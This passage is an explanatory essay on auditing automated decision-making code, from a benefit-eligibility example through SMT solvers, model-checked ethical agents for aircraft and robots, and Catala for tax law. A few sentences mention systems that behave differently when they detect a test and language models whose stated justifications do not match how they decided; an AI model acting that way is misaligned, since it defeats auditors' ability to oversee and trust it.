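# Interrogating decision-making code: methods for checking how automated systems reach their outputs

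## What it means to interrogate decision-making code

Computer programs now make many decisions that officials, clerks and drivers used to make. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article, lists counting votes, approving loans, choosing taxpayers for audit and granting or denying visas. To interrogate such a program is to read it, run it on chosen inputs or prove statements about it, to find out whether its decisions follow the legal, ethical or design requirements that ought to govern them. These requirements are the program's normative principles. The person who interrogates the program is the examiner, who may be a regulator, a court's expert, a researcher, a journalist or someone whose application the program turned down.

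The methods are easiest to follow on a very small program. Suppose a law grants a monthly benefit to anyone with an income below 1,200 euros, and to anyone with at least one child and an income below 1,500. A programmer writes this:

```
if income < 1200:
    pay
else if income < 1500:
    if children > 1:
        pay
    else:
        refuse
else:
    refuse
```

The code's only mistake is using `>` instead of `>=`, so it requires more than one child where the law requires at least one. With whole-euro incomes from 0 to 9,999 and 0 to 9 children, there are 100,000 possible inputs. The program decides 300 of them wrongly, refusing every household with exactly one child and an income from 1,200 to 1,499 euros.

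### The whole program, and the reasons it gives

An examiner needs to look at everything between the application form and the decision. Decision-making code includes the steps that prepare the data, any learned model (a decision rule fitted to data by a computer rather than written by a programmer), and whatever the program then does with the model's output. Faults in the code around the rule can do as much damage as faults in the rule itself. Suppose an earlier step converts weekly pay to monthly pay by multiplying by four, instead of multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12. A childless applicant on 290 euros a week then enters the benefit program at 1,160 euros a month and gets the money, although her monthly income is actually about 1,257 euros. Checking only the comparisons above would not reveal the error. In *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) therefore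 analyse the code as it runs, using soid, a tool they built for questioning a self-driving car's code after a crash. In one of their cases, a health risk was misjudged because the code around the decision model misused a programming interface, although the model was correct on its own terms.

Asking a system for its reasons is simpler than examining its code but less reliable, because the code that makes an error also produces the stated reasons. A mother with one child and 1,350 euros a month might get a letter wrongly stating that her income exceeds the limit for her household. The program prints that sentence whenever it reaches the inner `refuse`, so a childless applicant with the same income gets the same letter, correctly. Judson and colleagues make the same point with two cars, one that drives reasonably and one that looks for chances to cause collisions. Both could explain a crash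 by stating that going straight had seemed unlikely to cause one.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, report that the justifications language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, and that an adversary can exploit common explanation methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. Logs are better evidence, but Kroll and colleagues note that someone can rewrite a log to show events that never happened. A manufacturer's claims are also no substitute for examining the system. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation device that reached patients because its manufacturer's claims were trusted, and a subtle software bug in it led to six accidents and three deaths. Even when the code is published, an applicant may still wonder whether the same code ran on her case. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic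 proofs to address this.

### Kinds of audit and kinds of access

Much of the literature calls this sort of examination an audit. The word comes from the Latin for a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of oral accounts (Mökander, 2023, *Auditing of AI*). One branch, ethics-based auditing, checks whether a system, or the organisation behind it, behaves consistently with stated principles. Mökander, crediting Mittelstadt, divides it into three approaches. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind decisions, a code audit reviews the source code, and an impact audit investigates what effects the outputs have, how severe they are and how common.

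The three kinds of audit would reveal quite different things about the benefit program. A functionality audit would examine why the income limit rises for families, and might find no fault in the reasoning. A code audit could find the missing equals sign. An impact audit would start from the refused families, and only it could show how much the error matters. The 300 inputs are 0.3% of the possible ones, but that percentage doesn't show how many people are affected, because real applicants for a low-income benefit are likely to cluster around the limits and one-child families are common. Mökander treats the approaches as complementary, which seems right.

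He also insists that the auditor be independent of whoever runs the system. Even independent examiners have different aims. Professional auditors largely produce comfort, a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, whereas activist researchers look for injustice. Examiners also have access to different things, which limits what they can conclude.

With black-box access, the examiner can submit inputs and see outputs but can't see inside the system. With white-box access, she can read the code or, for a learned model, its parameters (the numbers set by training). Usage of these terms varies. Casper and colleagues use "white-box" for full access to a model's internals, including the ability to train it further, and put source code, documentation and training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The distinction matters for learned models because the source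 code may contain only the learning procedure, while the resulting decision rule is in the parameters.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and requires no knowledge of its workings. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. These positions are compatible, but the two papers disagree over how far to trust the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats results from black-box audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on exactly those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. A program that can tell a test from ordinary use could also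 change its outputs only when tested.

### Reading and testing

With white-box access, the obvious first step is to read the code. An attentive reader comparing it with the law has a good chance of catching `children > 1` in nine lines, but a poor chance in a hundred thousand. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that endangered most internet users. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, but it passed an open review and then went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools built to find that class of error also missed it. Programmers can also write code that is meant to mislead, and there is an annual contest for programs that misbehave, for instance by miscounting votes, while looking innocent to other programmers. Reading the code may also not be enough to determine what a program does, because the same line can behave differently with another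 version of the software it relies on.

Testing avoids the problem of interpretation by running the program. The examiner picks an input, works out what the law requires, and compares that with the program's output. If she picks at random from the 100,000 inputs, each test has a 0.3% chance of landing on a wrongly decided case, so the probability that a hundred tests all miss is 0.997 to the power of 100, or about 74%. Getting that below 5% takes about a thousand tests. A hundred tests without an error are therefore weak evidence that the program is correct, and even ten thousand would not prove it. Kroll and colleagues write that no amount of testing makes an observer certain of what the computer would do in an untested situation.

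Reading code and testing it work much better together. An examiner who can see the numbers 1,200, 1,500 and 1 in the code will test values around them: incomes of 1,199, 1,200, 1,499 and 1,500, each with zero, one and two children. Two of these twelve tests expose the error.

### Running the program on unknowns

Symbolic execution takes the combination further by running the program on unknowns instead of concrete values, so that income is some number *i* and the number of children some number *c*. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes how the tool tracks each path through the program. The tool records the current value of every variable in terms of the unknowns, along with a formula, called the path condition, that specifies what must be true of the unknowns for a run to get this far. At the first comparison, the tool splits into two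 copies, one continuing with the condition *i* < 1200 and the other with *i* ≥ 1200. When every copy has reached a decision, the tool has found four paths through the benefit program.

| Path condition | Inputs covered | The code | The law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* < 1200 | 12,000 | pays | pays |
| 1200 ≤ *i* < 1500 and *c* > 1 | 2,400 | pays | pays |
| 1200 ≤ *i* < 1500 and *c* ≤ 1 | 600 | refuses | refuses if *c* = 0, pays if *c* = 1 |
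| *i* ≥ 1500 | 85,000 | refuses | refuses |

Each row covers as many inputs as hundreds or thousands of test runs would. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) observes that if every path is correct, so is the program. But a path groups inputs that the code treats alike, and the law may group them differently. An examiner who tried one case per path, and happened to choose a childless applicant for the path with 600 inputs, would see four correct decisions and miss the error, so she has to compare the whole class of inputs on each path with the rule.

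An SMT solver can make this comparison for her. The initials stand for "satisfiability modulo theories", and the solver is a program that decides whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true. If one exists, it returns an example. The formula here states that law and code disagree:

[*i* < 1200 or (*i* < 1500 and *c* ≥ 1)] differs from [*i* < 1200 or (*i* < 1500 and *c* > 1)]

The overview article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes the usual method, which has two components. The first ignores the arithmetic, treats each comparison as a true-or-false variable, and searches for a combination that makes the formula true. The second checks whether any numbers fit that combination. For the law and the program to differ, *i* < 1200 must be false, *i* < 1500 must be true, and exactly one of *c* ≥ 1 and *c* > 1 must hold. Of the two candidates this leaves, the solver discards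 the one that requires a household to have both more than one child and fewer than one. The other requires at least one child and no more than one, so the solver returns an instance, such as an income of 1,200 euros and one child. Because the discarded candidate is impossible, the program never pays anyone whom the law excludes, and all its errors go against the applicant. Once the programmer has added the missing equals sign, the same query has no solution, which amounts to a proof that the program matches the law for every input.

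Solvers can also reason about numbers as machines store them, which human readers often get wrong. In signed 32-bit arithmetic, adding 2<sup>30</sup> to 2<sup>30</sup> gives a negative number. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes a routine search procedure that looks correct but fails for this reason.

The weakness of symbolic execution is that a program can have too many paths to explore. Thirty yes-or-no comparisons in a row can produce over a billion paths, and loops can produce even more. Baldoni and colleagues think exhaustive exploration is unlikely to scale beyond small applications. In practice, people explore only part of the program, which can find errors but can't rule out others. This is still useful. During the development of Windows 7, such tools at Microsoft found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by testing with malformed files, and other methods had missed the bugs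 they found.

### Asking what would have happened

Unlike an examiner of the whole program, the mother with one child and 1,350 euros wants to know only what made the difference in her case. A counterfactual query is a question about what the program would or might have decided if specified inputs had been different. Judson and colleagues distinguish two forms. A "might" question is whether at least one of the altered cases leads to a given decision, and a "would" question is whether all of them do. A solver handles both by searching for an example. For a "would" question, it searches for an exception, and the answer is yes if there is none.

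An examiner could ask whether she would have received the benefit with some other number of children, and the answer is yes, with two. She would not have received it with every other number, because the program still refuses her with none. The most revealing question is whether, at every possible income, an applicant with one child would get the same decision as an applicant with none. For this code the answer is yes, so the first child never affects the decision, although the law was supposed to make it count. An examiner could ask this without having found the faulty line, and the answer would lead to that line.

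These questions are about the program and its inputs. Examining the code cannot show whether a second child would have lowered the mother's earnings, because that depends on the world outside the program.

### What no checker can decide

No tool can correctly answer every question about every program. Kroll and colleagues trace this limit to Alan Turing's halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever finish. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the algorithm can't exist.

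The limit on checking whether a program stops also applies to nearly every other question about its behaviour. Any piece of code that never touches the application can be placed in front of the corrected benefit program. The combined program then pays a one-child household on 1,350 euros if and only if the added code finishes. So a checker that could always tell whether a program pays this household could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem generalises this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

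This result rules out a method that works on *every* program, but an examiner usually has one particular program to check. The benefit code has no loops, only four paths, and no operation harder than comparing whole numbers. The solver can settle any question of the kind above, and so could running the code on all 100,000 inputs. For harder programs, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko's *Proving Program Termination* shows that a tool can still be useful if its answers must always be correct but it may return "unknown". Another approach is to bound the question. It may be undecidable whether a program *ever* pays, but one can find out whether it pays within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Judson and colleagues similarly have the investigator fix a window within which the decision must come.

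Kroll and colleagues go further, concluding that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Taken literally, this does not follow, because a solver can prove things about the benefit program even though nobody designed it for proof. It is sound as practical advice, since the programs that matter are large, and examiners usually run out of time or computing power long before they reach the limits Turing proved. Two ordinary 32-bit inputs already have about 18 quintillion combinations.

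### Whether the code is right and whether the rule is right

Everything the solver established held only relative to a formula that somebody had written. Such a formula is a specification, a normative principle stated precisely enough to check a program or a proof against it. Anyone examining the code therefore has to ask both whether it matches the specification and whether the specification matches the principle. Mökander borrows a similar pair of questions from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and co-authors, calling "did we build the system right?" technical and "did we build the right system?" normative.

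The benefit formula takes the number of children as a given whole number. Legislators or a court will have to decide whether a child who lives with each parent on alternate weeks counts for both, whether a student of twenty is a child, and whether income means pay before or after tax. Kroll and colleagues observe that laws are imprecise by nature and often on purpose, so people can still argue over whether a program's proven properties are the ones the law requires. Some specifications are themselves in dispute, which Judson and colleagues give as a reason why checking systems before release cannot replace questioning them afterwards. Casper and colleagues warn that a system may pass a simple statistical test for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased.

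An error on one question can also hide an error on the other. When the solver finds a disagreement, it shows only that two formulas differ, and somebody has to check the law to see which is wrong. If the person who wrote the specification had misread "at least one child" in the same way as the programmer, the proof would have succeeded, and the program would still refuse every one-child family with an income between the two limits.

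## An unmanned aircraft with ranked ethical rules

The benefit program contained no statement of the law it was supposed to follow, so an examiner had to write one before a solver could check anything. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) instead wrote the normative principles, ranked by seriousness, into the program that controls an unmanned aircraft, and then checked that the program acts on them. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the code for an earlier prototype, three emergencies to try it on and the time the checks took.

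Certification motivated the work. A regulator who certifies a piloted aircraft checks technical and legal requirements and leaves the rest to the pilot, who is expected to break the Rules of the Air (the traffic rules of aviation) if that saves a life. For an unmanned aircraft, somebody has to write such expectations down.

### An agent made of readable rules

The aircraft's software has two layers. Conventional control procedures fly the aircraft, and a program above them, called the rational agent, makes high-level decisions such as which route to take. The proofs concern only the agent.

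The agent follows a design called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. These are names for data the program stores. Its beliefs are what it currently records about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is now working on. A programmer also supplies plans, which determine what the agent does in a given situation. Here is one from the prototype, with the notation slightly tidied:

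```
+!missionComplete :
    { B polled(veh), B all_well, B route(R) }
    <- enactRoute(R)
```

The first line triggers the plan when the agent acquires the goal of completing its mission. The braces hold the conditions, which require the agent to believe that it has polled the vehicle's sensors, that all is well and that it has a route R. If they are met, the agent sends R to the flight controls. Anyone who knows the notation can therefore see why the aircraft took a route, whereas a driving agent trained on data has no such lines to read.

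A separate rule defines `all_well` as true whenever the agent has no belief that the brakes have failed, so the agent treats a missing warning as a sign that all is well.

The agent reasons about ethics only when no ordinary plan applies, or when it has tried one and it isn't working. Dennis and colleagues assume that the ordinary plans are ethical by default and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. When those plans fail or don't apply, the agent sends its goal and a list of ethical concerns to a separate planner. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the concerns it risks violating, and the agent chooses among them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that exceptional circumstances may call for planning or learning techniques that are hard to verify, so a verifiable agent judges what they propose. The prototype used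 a stand-in for the planner, with plans hard-coded for each emergency.

### Choosing when every plan violates something

Dennis and colleagues discuss an earlier design for military aircraft in which an ethical component vetoes bad plans. A veto doesn't help when every available plan is bad, so they let their own agent violate an ethical concern, but only if it has no better option.

The general ranking puts harm to people as the worst violation, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines such a policy as a finite set of principles with a total order, so any two can be compared, although they may tie. Each phase of flight has its own concrete version of the ranking, because moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air and dangerous on the ground. Every concern in that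 version gets a number, with higher numbers for worse violations.

Dennis's 2021 slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe how the agent compares two plans. It ignores the violations they share, and the plan with the more serious remaining violation is worse. If the worst remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse.

In one of the prototype's emergencies, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land:

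| Landing site | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The road and the field with people both break the low-flying rule, so that violation doesn't affect the choice between them. The field also poses a risk to people, ranked 5, while the road poses a risk to infrastructure, ranked 4, so the road is better. The field with power lines has the same two violations as the road and two more, so the agent lands on the road.

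The agent treats one rank-5 violation as worse than any number of rank-4 violations. It also ignores how likely or how large a harm is, because Dennis and colleagues record only whether a plan violates a concern. A field with one walker at its far edge gets the same label as a field with a crowd. Dennis's slides list reasoning about risk and uncertainty among the topics still to be explored.

The other two emergencies, like this one, came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. The agent turns left, which risks damage to the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2). Turning right would risk damage to the aircraft (1) and hitting a member of staff (3), and going straight on would risk hitting a manned aircraft (4).

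In the last case, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then produces three options. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (2). A return to base risks a mid-air collision (4). An emergency landing risks a low-flying violation (2), a collision with objects on the ground (3) and a mid-air collision (4). The agent turns left, and when the intruder matches that turn as well, the agent returns to base.

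### Searching every possible run

The three emergencies test the system in only three situations. Model checking searches every state a system can reach for one that violates a specification. A state is a snapshot of everything that affects what the program does next. In this system, that means the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has already tried.

Dennis's slides illustrate the idea with an agent that has two rules. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and it follows a path if it believes there is one. Each belief may be present or absent, which gives four situations, and the checker tries them all. There are only four because other software has already reduced sensor readings with countless possible values, such as the distance to an obstacle, to these two beliefs.

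The checker runs the aircraft's agent one step at a time from the initial state, branching wherever the outside world could respond in more than one way. In the head-on emergency, the intruder might appear or disappear at any point, so each plan might succeed or fail. A branch can stop when it reaches a state the checker has already visited, because the search covers everything that could follow from that state. A finite search can therefore cover endless runs, including one in which the intruder comes and goes forever.

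The examiner has to write the specification in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. Dennis and colleagues checked four formulas. If φ<sub>4</sub> stands for the concern about hitting another aircraft, the strictest of them is:

□ (B concern(φ<sub>4</sub>) → B others_violate([φ<sub>4</sub>]))

The square means "always", B means "the agent believes" and the arrow means "if … then". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting another aircraft, it also believes that every plan it hasn't yet tried carries the same risk. The other formulas have the same structure, with longer lists of risks. For example, if the chosen plan risks hitting objects on the ground, every untried plan must risk either that or a mid-air collision.

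All four formulas held. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on an iMac with a 3.06 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory.

Had a formula failed, the checker would have produced a counterexample, a sequence of states that leads to the violation. Suppose a programmer had reversed the comparison, so that the agent picked the worst plan instead of the best. The counterexample would run like this:

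1. The aircraft is cruising and the agent has no belief about an intruder.
2. A sensor reports an intruder head-on, and the agent turns right.
3. The intruder is still there, and the planner returns three plans.
4. The agent selects the emergency landing, which risks a mid-air collision, although it has not tried turning left, which only breaks the turn-right rule.

The fourth state makes the formula false, and the steps before it show the engineer how the aircraft got there.

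The four formulas can all be true even when the agent makes the wrong choice. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing over the return to base. This is clearly wrong, because the landing risks every violation that the return does, plus two more. All four formulas still hold, because the return also risks a mid-air collision, which is on every list of concerns. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, and these would be needed to rule out the bad landing.

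Dennis's slides describe two broader checks on the aircraft. The first used anonymous plans instead of three particular ones and gave them every combination of violated concerns, to confirm that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. The second kept the landing sites fixed and varied which were available, to confirm that the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available.

### The cost of checking the program itself

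In ordinary model checking, someone first writes a simplified model of the system, and the result applies to the program only if the model accurately represents it. Agent Java PathFinder, the tool used here, avoids this source of error by running the agent's actual code. However, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) notes that checking programs directly is typically much slower. The aircraft check took roughly 0.4 seconds per state.

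This is tolerable for 54 states, but the number of states can grow very fast. With four concerns, a plan can carry any of 16 combinations of labels, so three anonymous plans have 4,096 possible combinations. With ten concerns, they have more than a billion. Careful encoding can merge many of these cases, but the 2013 paper does not settle how well the approach scales.

The checker's specification language had no terms for ethics, so Dennis and colleagues made the agent store extra beliefs about which plans it had tried and what each would violate. They call this undesirable because additions made only for the proof can affect how the program runs. An examiner repeating the check on someone else's aircraft would need white-box access and probably the designer's cooperation.

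### From aircraft to robots

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) later applied the same approach to a physical robot in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They add an ethical layer on top of the robot's normal controller. The layer simulates what would happen if the robot carried out each available task, and a BDI agent compares the predicted outcomes. The layer can also propose actions, because a robot that only vetoes bad ones might stand by while someone comes to harm. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, logs the process for later scrutiny.

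Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the ethical code. The laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey orders and preserve itself, in that order of priority. They chose the laws because they were familiar, not because they thought them a workable code of ethics. Dennis and Fisher describe the proof, in which the checker isolated the decision-making agent and gave it two or three possible tasks. For each law and each pair of tasks, the checker tried every possibility, with one task preferable, the other preferable, or neither. The proof showed that the agent chose a task that violated the law of self-preservation only if every alternative violated one of the two higher laws. Bremner and colleagues also ran experiments with real robots, and they describe their controller as the first whose ethical reasoning anyone had formally verified.

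More recent work still focuses on small sets of explicit rules. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, build a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions instead of a ranking, then check it with temporal-logic queries. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) again proposes a BDI agent and Agent Java PathFinder. It suggests translating the verified formulas into natural language so that people without formal training can judge whether they match what the system is supposed to do.

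### A correct proof of a bad ranking

That suggestion bears on the most serious objection, which is that the proof establishes that the agent follows its ranking, but the ranking may be wrong. The 2013 paper contains an accidental example of this gap between specification and principle. In the printed code for the brake failure, the ranks are reversed, with damage to the aircraft itself at rank 4 and hitting the manned aircraft at rank 1. This is probably an error in the listing, since the text gives the correct order and the agent turns left. But an agent that applied the printed ranks would follow its policy exactly by going straight on into the manned aircraft.

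As with the benefit program, a checker would miss this mistake if the specification shared it.

One response is to have the people affected approve the ranking. Dennis and Fisher reject this as insufficient, citing a mistake they made themselves. They had programmed a smart home with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits an action with bad consequences only under certain conditions. One condition is that nothing bad may be the means to something good. They assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses resources, and 10 to people being safe. Then they considered a fire in the dark, when people would need the lights on to see their way out. Safety far outweighed the use of resources, but having the lights on counted as bad and was a means to safety, so the program ruled it out and the house did not evacuate.

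The numbers look harmless, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved them without seeing the problem. They therefore answer the objection by checking two sorts of property. The first establishes that the program applies its ethical theory correctly. The second covers situations where the right answer is clear. For example, the house must always evacuate in a fire, by day or by night, and the aircraft may land on a road only when no field is available.

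This works well for blunders but doesn't help much with real disagreement. Everyone agrees that the smart home should evacuate people. Whether an aircraft should destroy itself to spare an animal is less obvious, and a scenario can't test that ranking until somebody decides which outcome is right. Even for the smart home, the researchers who built it could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating resource use as a side effect of the lights being on rather than a means to the rescue. That changes only the description of cause and effect, not the theory, but it determines whether people get out.

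### False beliefs and faulty sensors

Every formula in the aircraft proof is about what the agent believes. If a camera misses the people in the field during the low-fuel emergency, the planner no longer attaches the rank-5 label, and landing there would violate only the low-flying rule. The planner therefore prefers the field to the road, where landing would also endanger infrastructure, and the aircraft lands among the people. The proof remains valid because the agent chose the best plan given its beliefs.

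The 2013 paper overstates its result when it concludes that one can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices. The 2016 article claims only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but say that one can show it acts for the right reasons. They add that the lower-level parts of such systems are also found in machines without autonomy, and that engineers have well-understood ways to validate them.

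That is convincing for the flight controls, but less so for the software that detects people in a field and labels a plan as dangerous to them, because the pilot does that in a piloted aircraft. The agent can choose well only if those labels are accurate, and the researchers wrote them by hand in the prototype.

Researchers can at least make the dependence explicit. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. According to Dennis's slides, they proved that if the robot can always find a safe path to the person when it believes the person is in danger, the person doesn't fall in. Engineers can then test the assumption about paths separately. The researchers also used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely a fall was, which a yes-or-no proof can't do. After an accident,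 a log like the one from Bremner and colleagues' black box would let an investigator compare the agent's beliefs with what was there.

### Situations nobody listed

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that an unmanned aircraft's surroundings and permitted policies will change during operation, faster than current model checkers can follow. This is less of a problem for a fixed program, because the checking happens before the flight and covers every combination of the listed beliefs. It remains a problem if the ranking itself changes, or if the aircraft meets a situation its designers never listed.

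The 2013 paper assumes that designers know all the contexts in advance and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to choose between actions. For example, one context may rank a collision with a vehicle as worse than damage to the aircraft, and another may rank a breach of airspace as worse than the same damage, but neither ranks the collision against the breach. Dennis's slides describe a later system, Juno, in which designers specify when and how the ethical rules change. Some changes can then be checked in advance, provided that somebody foresaw them. For systems that learn their users' values during operation, Dennis and Fisher suggest storing the learned values as explicit rules, then having the system recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag any preference that conflicts with them.

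## Benefits and tax law written as code

Legislators have already written the rules for a tax or a benefit, often down to exact dollar amounts, whereas Dennis and colleagues had to choose the aircraft's ranking of harms themselves. The examiner checks whether the official program computes what the statute requires. Errors can affect many people at once. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) cite a faulty program at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that left nearly a million Americans with the wrong pandemic relief payment or none.

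Some writers call benefits and tax law computational law, because the text roughly defines a calculation and leaves officials little to judge. It is still hard to program. In French agencies, lawyers write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without consulting the statute. When the specification is ambiguous, the two groups spend hours on the phone clarifying it.

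Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed, removes the need for an intermediate document between the statute and the code. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together, and the programmer writes the code for each paragraph directly beneath its text. The lawyer reviews the code but isn't expected to write any. A reader of the finished file can compare the law and the code paragraph by paragraph.

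### A general rule and its exceptions

Statutes tend to state a general rule and then qualify it in later provisions. Under section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, people who sell their main home pay no income tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. The next one raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership requirement, both meet the residence requirement, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the previous two years.

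In most programming languages the special case has to come first, so the programmer must rearrange the law. Catala keeps the law's order by using default logic, in which a general rule holds unless an exception applies. Slightly simplified, the cap looks like this:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
    under condition paragraph_A_applies
    consequence equals $500,000
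```

The name `paragraph_A_applies` stands for the couple's conditions, which the programmer defines separately. To find the cap, the program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it determines the cap, and if none applies, the program uses the general rule. If several apply and nothing ranks one above the others, the program stops with an error.

Suppose a couple gains $400,000 on a house that the wife has owned for ten years and both have lived in for three, and neither has sold another home recently. The exception applies, so the cap is $500,000 and the whole gain is untaxed. For a single seller with the same gain, the cap stays at $250,000 and the remaining $150,000 counts as income. If the programmer had forgotten the word `exception`, the single seller's result would be the same, but the couple would have two applicable caps and the program would stop. In many other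 languages, the program would use whichever value came last, without warning.

Catala's compiler, which translates the code into a general-purpose language, could also introduce errors, so Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant to prove the central translation step correct. In the process, they discovered that the theorem they had first set out to prove was false. The proof does not cover misreadings of the statute, which only the lawyer can guard against.

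Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers can follow the code by showing the first paragraph of section 121 and its Catala version to 18 law students with no programming experience. They had planted a bug in the code by reversing a comparison sign. After a 15-minute question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but only two of those seven had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues find this very encouraging, given that the students had had a two-hour introduction. The result is weak support for using review as a safeguard, although the students were French and didn't know American tax law, and a specialist would probably do better.

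### A bug in the French family benefits

The larger trial of Catala covered French family benefits, which depend on the number of dependent children, who has custody of them, and the household's income and location. The rules take up 27 articles of the Social Security Code, plus various executive orders. The Catala version has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law.

Merigoux and colleagues ran test cases through their program and the state's online benefits simulator, and found no differences. The simulator didn't cover children in the custody of social services, so they couldn't compare that case. But its source code was public, as part of a project called OpenFisca, and they read the 365 lines that dealt with family benefits. They found that the simulator applied the income cap to single-child families in overseas territories, whom article L755-12 exempts. OpenFisca's developers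 fixed the bug once they heard about it.

Black-box tests had missed the bug because only a household that was overseas, had one child and earned more than the cap would reveal it. Reading the code exposed it because the code was short and the readers had just encoded every exception in the law themselves. However, the bug was in a simulator that estimates payments. Merigoux and colleagues did not compare their program with the software that calculates the actual payments, so the study doesn't show that any family lost money.

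Researchers have since worked on letting solvers do more of this comparison. Households have different numbers of children, so a program stores the children as a list of varying length, which is hard to handle for a solver that expects a fixed set of numbers. *DueList* (2026) extends solvers to handle such lists and tries them on pieces of existing Catala programs, including one that computes income brackets for French housing benefits. The researchers chose these pieces and translated them by hand, so the results test the solver but don't show whether the housing benefits are calculated correctly. *CUTECat* (2024) applies concolic execution to Catala, which means running the program on concrete inputs while recording the path condition, then solving for inputs that would take a different path. Exceptions scattered across a statute make this harder, because the tool has to work out which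 of them apply together.

### The French income-tax program

Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, took on a much larger program that was already in use. The French tax authority, the DGFiP, computes income tax with code written in M, a language it designed in 1990. The 2018 version has 92,000 lines. In 1995 the DGFiP needed calculations involving returns from several years, and it no longer had the expertise to extend M. It added a layer in the language C instead, which had grown to 35,000 lines and which it has not published. (The later Catala paper gives lower figures, 80,000 and 6,000.)

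The DGFiP published most of the M code after freedom-of-information requests, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce a tax bill because they lacked the C layer and didn't know exactly what the M code meant. In a simplified example from Merigoux and colleagues, every household gets a tax break of at least a fixed amount, which can rise to a fifth of the tax owed for families with at least three children. The condition `CHILDRENCOUNT+0 > 2` identifies those families.

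M treats a blank box on the tax form as "undefined", and an undefined condition makes the whole result undefined. The seemingly pointless `+0` turns the blank into a 0, so a childless taxpayer who skips the box still gets the minimum tax break.

Working out such rules took over a year. At first the researchers typed invented cases into the DGFiP's online simulator and revised their description of M until the results matched. Later the DGFiP let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took no information away. Their replacement, Mlang, does not use the C layer and gives the same results as the old system on every case in the DGFiP's private test suite.

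That agreement shows that the new system computes what the old one did. If somebody misread the tax code when writing the M rules, Mlang will reproduce the mistake. Outsiders can now look for such mistakes because Mlang lets them run the calculation themselves. By 2020 the DGFiP had formally approved the switch, and the researchers expected Mlang to process all French returns within a few years. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) still describes the transition as work in progress.

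### Testing without the right answer

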